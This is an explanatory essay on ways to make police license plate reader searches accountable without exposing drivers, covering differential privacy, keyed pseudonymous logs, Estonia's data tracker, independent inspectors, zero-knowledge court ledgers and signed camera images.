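Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a published figure can reveal about any one person or car. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular car. A publishing procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

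Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the car in the data as without it. A neighbour who thought there was a 10% chance that police had searched for the car could raise that estimate to at most 23% after seeing the result.

Suppose a department wants to publish how many different cars its officers searched for in a month, and the true number is 8,000. Adding or removing one car changes the count by one, so the department can meet the definition at ε = 1 by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1. The published figure would be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, which makes it about as useful as the exact number.

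The Milwaukee officer who searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times would have added only one car to that count. Nobody could have distinguished it from the noise, which protects the girlfriend but also hides the officer. Counting searches instead of cars doesn't solve the problem. One car could then account for 124 searches, and hiding it would take noise with a standard deviation of about 175. That much noise would hardly affect San Jose's total of 261,711 searches, but it would obscure the 38 or so protest searches in Tulsa.

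A more useful figure would be the number of cars that a single officer searched for more than 50 times. In Milwaukee it was at least two. But if the added noise had a standard deviation of 1.4, a department with no such cars would report two or more about 7% of the time, so a figure of two would be weak evidence. A statewide figure of 40 would be strong evidence of a problem, though readers wouldn't know which departments to ask about it.

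Privacy losses also add up. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 could together reveal as much about a car as one report at ε = 12, which would give almost no protection. To keep the whole year within ε = 1, the department would have to add twelve times as much noise to each report, with a standard deviation of about 17.

Totals are best at revealing policies that an agency follows openly but hasn't advertised. The school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than half of their searches to check where pupils lived, and a breakdown by purpose would have shown this without identifying any family. Washington State requires agencies to post yearly totals but not to break searches down by purpose, even though their logs must record the type of offence.

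### Codes in place of names

A log with consistent pseudonyms replaces each officer's name and each plate number with a code that stays the same across entries. Readers could see that officer A searched for plate B 124 times in two months, always giving "investigation" as the reason, without knowing who the officer or the plate's owner was. Someone with access to the names would still have to check whether the searches were justified.

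Flock's logs of outside agencies' searches no longer allow this. The website Have I Been Flocked? reports in *How to Request Audit Logs* that three asterisks now replace every officer's name and every plate. Flock's public portals have used codes such as "AF983-90D43" for officers, but not for plates. Van Pelt wrote in February 2026 that Flock had removed the officer codes too, although the website's guide still lists them.

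In a log meant to expose officers' conduct, using codes instead of their names helps to protect victims until someone has investigated. If the log names an officer who keeps searching for one car, people who know the officer may guess that the car belongs to an ex-partner.

The codes must also be hard to reverse, unlike the plain hashes in New York's taxi data. Plain hashes of license plates would be just as vulnerable. A plate with seven characters, each a letter or a digit, has 36⁷ possible combinations, or about 78 billion. A good graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so it could try every combination in about eight seconds. Real plates follow fixed formats, so there are even fewer combinations to try.

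A deliberately slow hash function would make decoding the whole log take much more computation, but it wouldn't stop a stalker who already knows the plate number. The stalker could hash that one number and search the log for the result.

Keyed pseudonyms prevent both attacks. The software mixes a long secret number, called a key, into the calculation. A given plate still produces the same code every time, but nobody can compute that code without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess.

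Someone has to keep the key safe, because a leak would expose the plates in every log that used it. The police and Flock already have the plates, so they would learn nothing new by holding the key, but an outside inspector would be a better choice because readers would have more reason to trust the codes. The inspector could also change the key every month to limit the damage from a leak. The Milwaukee officer's searches, which ran from late March to late May, would then have appeared under three codes. He searched for his girlfriend's car an average of twice a day, so April alone would still have shown about 60 searches.

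Even a perfect key doesn't protect a driver from someone who knows when a search took place. Suppose a man was in his partner's car when police stopped it at 9:14 one evening and looked up the plate. If he finds the entry for that minute, he learns the car's code and can follow every other search for it, including any that police made after his partner asked them for help. San Jose's police run about 30 searches an hour, so there would usually be only one or two entries for him to choose from. If the log gave only the date, there would be about 700.

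Removing the time would also hide useful clues, such as the Georgia police chief's searches between midnight and 4 a.m. A log could instead divide the day into a few long blocks. Officers' free-text reasons can also identify people, so the log should replace them with a fixed list of offences.

Pseudonymous logs are good for exposing obsessive searching, but an officer who looks up a stranger's car once leaves a single entry that looks ordinary. The driver might recognize that search as improper but couldn't find it without knowing the code that stands for the car in the log.

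### Seeing who looked you up

A driver could find such a search if the agency let people see their own records. Estonia has the most developed system of this kind. Since 2017 its data tracker has let residents log in to a government website and see which public bodies have looked at their data, when and why.

The tracker exposed a problem within months. A newspaper found that whenever a family doctor opened a patient's file, the health system also displayed the patient's close relatives and their personal ID codes, according to ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale*. The newspaper called these illegal queries. The software made them automatically, so no official had to be snooping. Although each person sees only one record, a fault that affects everyone can show up in any of them.

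Liisa Pakosta, the minister responsible, says the tracker has also helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack (Daily Baltic, *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases*, 2026). Its main weakness has been coverage. Agencies could choose whether to join, and only 22 of more than 300 databases had been connected by November 2026 (Tähismaa, *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*, 2026). Each agency also has to build its own connection (Information System Authority, *Data tracker*).

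On 26 November 2026 Estonia's government approved a bill that would make joining compulsory, including for databases used by the police and the security service. Parliament hasn't yet passed it. A draft from July, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), sets a start date of 1 January 2028 and would normally let people see searches from the previous three years.

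The bill would let authorities temporarily withhold the entry for a search from the public if it could compromise a criminal case or national security, according to Teige's *When Police Searches Stay Hidden*. Under the July draft, the entry would appear once the restriction ended. This is a sensible compromise, since a suspect who learned of a search immediately could destroy evidence. But an officer stalking someone could invent an investigation to justify the delay, so an outsider needs to check which entries are still hidden.

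The draft also makes the agency that requested the data responsible for reporting the search. The database that supplied the data may also report the search, unless the requesting agency has restricted the person's right to know. A mandatory second report to an inspector would make it harder for an agency to leave out its own misconduct.

Estonia's system would be difficult to copy for license plate readers because it depends on personal ID codes, and a plate identifies a car that several people may drive. The July draft exempts databases that don't contain these codes, which could include a database that stores only plates.

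Stanley and Marlow's consent rule for shared cars could let an abusive officer block a partner's request. To prevent this, the rule could cover only the car's locations, and each driver could separately see who had searched for the car. But a husband could still learn that a detective had looked up the car the day after his wife secretly went to the police. A victim support agency could review such requests before releasing anything, though this would be slow.

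Many Flock searches also have no single subject. When police in Tempe, Arizona, searched for any red vehicle near a protest, they might have seen dozens of cars. Even if every owner received a notice, each would learn only that police had seen their own car.

### Researchers and inspectors

Approved researchers could examine all the results from that search. They could also test whether police search some neighbourhoods more than others, and measure how often an alert leads officers to stop the wrong car. They need detailed records to do this, but they can publish findings without naming anyone.

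The research exception in Washington State's 2026 law may be hard to use, because another clause forbids agencies to disclose plate data "except as required in a judicial proceeding". A cautious police lawyer could rely on that clause to turn researchers away. The exception also covers only data without identities, so researchers would struggle to find an officer who was fixated on one person.

Researchers who rely on a data holder's goodwill may avoid criticizing it, and may not notice if it gives them incomplete data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had supplied to academics left out about half of its American users. European Union law now addresses part of this problem. Since October 2025, researchers can demand internal data from the largest online platforms if a national regulator, rather than the platform, has approved them, but no similar rule covers police databases.

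An independent inspector can see everything, including names, and can question the officers involved, so in principle an inspection can catch almost any abuse that leaves a trace. In Estonia, for example, the office of the Chancellor of Justice, an independent watchdog, examined how the Financial Intelligence Unit obtained bank statements through a register meant for debt enforcement. It found that the unit had no adequate legal basis for this, and Justice Minister Pakosta suspended the unit's access in the summer of 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026).

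The suspension lasted more than a year, until parliament passed rules in October 2026 on when the unit may request bank data. The finance minister called the suspension disproportionate. The unit's head said that if fraudsters moved stolen Finnish money into an Estonian account, his staff couldn't tell Finland where it had gone, according to Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026). The inspection led to a real constraint on the unit without publishing anyone's bank statements, but the constraint also hampered investigators.

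The usual objection to inspectors is that they are prone to capture, because they often come from the same profession as the people they inspect, work with them every day, and depend on them for information. If the inspector's reports are also secret, the public can't tell whether the agency is following the rules or the inspector is being lenient. Palo Alto's outside auditor, whose firm also worked for Flock, couldn't settle what had happened there.

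Several of the other designs can help keep inspectors honest. If a pseudonymous log shows that an officer searched for one car 124 times and the inspector reports no problems, journalists can ask why. Using a lottery to choose which departments to inspect, as Brazil did for its audits, would also stop inspectors from sparing their friends.

### Proving that a secret record follows the rules

All of these designs depend on an accurate log. An agency could leave out a search or change an entry before an inspector arrives. Cryptography can make this harder without opening the log to the public.

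In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed such a system for American court orders that make technology companies hand over a user's data. Judges often seal these orders so that the suspect doesn't find out, and then forget to unseal them. The secrecy can also hide crimes. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

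The system uses a public ledger. Courts, police and companies can add entries to it, but nobody can delete them. Most entries are commitments, which fix a document's contents without showing them, like a sealed envelope. To make a commitment, the software adds a random 256-bit number to the document and hashes the result. Nobody can work out the document by guessing, as they could with a hashed plate, because they would have to guess the random number too. The author can't later swap in a different document, because its hash wouldn't match.

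A request for someone's emails would go through these steps:

1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The police send the order to the company. They post a commitment to their request, with a proof that it matches an order a judge has committed to.
3. The company checks the order and supplies the data. It posts a commitment to its reply, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
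4. Anyone can check the proofs. When the seal expires, the judge releases the order and the random number, and anyone can hash them to confirm that the order hasn't changed.

The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks a friend whether he swapped them. A friend who was only guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. If the friend does get 20 in a row right, the man is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

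Frankle and colleagues use a version that needs no questions and answers. The police produce a 287-byte file showing, for example, that the email address in their request matches the one in the judge's order. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, they can prove that it matches one of the last 1,000 orders. Anyone can check even that proof in about a third of a second.

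The forged Brooklyn orders would probably have failed this test, because no judge would have posted matching commitments. An honest company would have noticed that the proof was missing or invalid.

The system can also add up figures that each judge wants to keep secret. Suppose one judge issued seven orders and another issued four. Each judge splits their number into three random parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of three courts.

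| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 7 orders | 412 | −918 | 513 | 7 |
| Judge with 4 orders | −250 | 731 | −477 | 4 |
| Sum at each court | 162 | −187 | 36 | 11 |

Each court sees only its own column. When the courts combine their sums, they get the total of 11 without learning either judge's number. The actual design uses 12 appeals courts and a form of arithmetic in which the parts reveal nothing on their own. In tests with made-up data, it added figures from 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds. It can also count how many judges issued more than ten orders against one company, though this takes much longer.

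### What the proofs can't show

A valid proof shows that the records agree with one another, but not that they match what happened. If the police and a company both wanted to hide a request, they could post nothing. Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology can prevent this. They suggest that judges check the ledger whenever prosecutors use data from such requests as evidence, but this check would miss surveillance that never leads to a trial.

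The proofs also can't show that an order was justified. A judge who approved every request without reading it would produce a flawless ledger. The system assumes that courts post their orders honestly. Several institutions create its mathematical keys together, and they could forge proofs if all of them cheated.

This approach would be less useful for license plate readers, because officers usually search them without a judge's approval. A police department could still prove that every search cited a case opened beforehand. That would stop officers from inventing case numbers, but they could still cite a real case unrelated to the search. Flock could also post a daily cryptographic commitment to its complete log, which would reveal any later changes to old entries but not whether an officer had used a search to stalk someone.

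### Newer designs

Goldwasser and Park had earlier proposed similar proofs, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, for courts that interpret surveillance law in secret. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) offers a general rule that the procedures for collecting data in bulk should be public, even when the details of an investigation are not. The public could then debate whether police should be able to search for every car near a protest, even though it wouldn't know whom they had searched for last week.

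*Seldom* (2024) applies this to an anonymity network, a service that hides who is communicating with whom. Police could ask to unmask a user, and a group of independent operators would vote on the request. The ledger would publish each request after a fixed delay, as governments do with some secret documents. It could also show live statistics, so a sudden jump from ten requests a month to 10,000 would be visible immediately, well before the requests themselves were published.

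In a 2020 paper on what they call structured transparency, Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues argue that one technique rarely solves the whole problem. They list five separate needs. For a plate reader, these would mean that:

- the software can compare plates without showing the full database to the police;
- the answer reveals only the cars police are entitled to find;
- the captures are genuine;
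- the software ran the approved search;
- no single body can change the rules.

Noise helps with the answer, for example, but does nothing to show that the captures are genuine.

Some new cameras address that gap by attaching a digital signature to each photograph, so that anyone can detect later changes. But blurring a bystander's face for privacy also breaks the signature. VerITAS, a system that Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh described in 2024, uses zero-knowledge proofs to let an editor show that a published picture came from a signed original and was changed only in permitted ways, such as blurring or cropping. A city could use this to release footage of an arrest with bystanders' faces hidden.

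A signature can't show that the city released all of its footage, or that the camera was pointing at the part of the arrest that mattered. The signing can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it hadn't taken.

### Who would have to adopt them

The simpler designs are already in use somewhere, though seldom for police surveillance. The more elaborate ones are mostly prototypes.

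| Design | Status in late 2026 | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Totals with noise | Used for the 2020 US census | Police departments |
| Pseudonymous search logs | Codes for plates on one volunteer website | Flock and other suppliers |
| Access to one's own record | 22 databases in Estonia | Police and security agencies |
| Approved researchers | Large online platforms in the EU | Police departments |
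| Independent inspectors | Working in Estonia; random checks planned in Milwaukee | Legislatures and city councils |
| Ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs | Tested prototypes | Courts, police and technology companies |
| Signed images | On sale in some cameras; proofs of editing are experimental | Camera makers and police |

The federal judge whose work inspired the court ledger hoped that administrators would embrace it once it became a reality, according to MIT CSAIL (2018), the designers' computer science laboratory. There is no sign that the federal courts have done so. The designers showed that the computing is practical, but a ledger is of little use if only some judges and companies join, because a missing entry could then mean either misconduct or that the judge or company never joined.

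Estonia's experience suggests that waiting for agencies to volunteer doesn't work well even for a simple tool. After nine years, about 7% of the databases had joined its tracker. In *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the official explanation of the July draft, Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026) expect agencies to save time on answering people's questions but to pay for connecting and maintaining their systems. Most of the benefit goes to the people the agencies search for. Under the draft, the Information System Authority would enforce the duty to connect, and agencies would have to explain any exemption they claim.

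For American plate readers, the supplier is the most practical place to start. One change to Flock's software could put keyed codes into the logs of thousands of police departments, which would otherwise each have to build their own system. Flock has no obvious commercial reason to do this, since its customers are the police, and its last major change to the logs removed information.

A state legislature could require any plate reader sold in the state to produce a coded search log, with the key held by an inspector who doesn't work for the police. Washington State already makes suppliers build in controls against unauthorized sharing and forbids them to change an agency's sharing settings without the agency's knowledge or consent. A log requirement would be harder to apply to federal agencies, because a state can control what its own police share with the Border Patrol but can't order the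 Border Patrol to publish a log.
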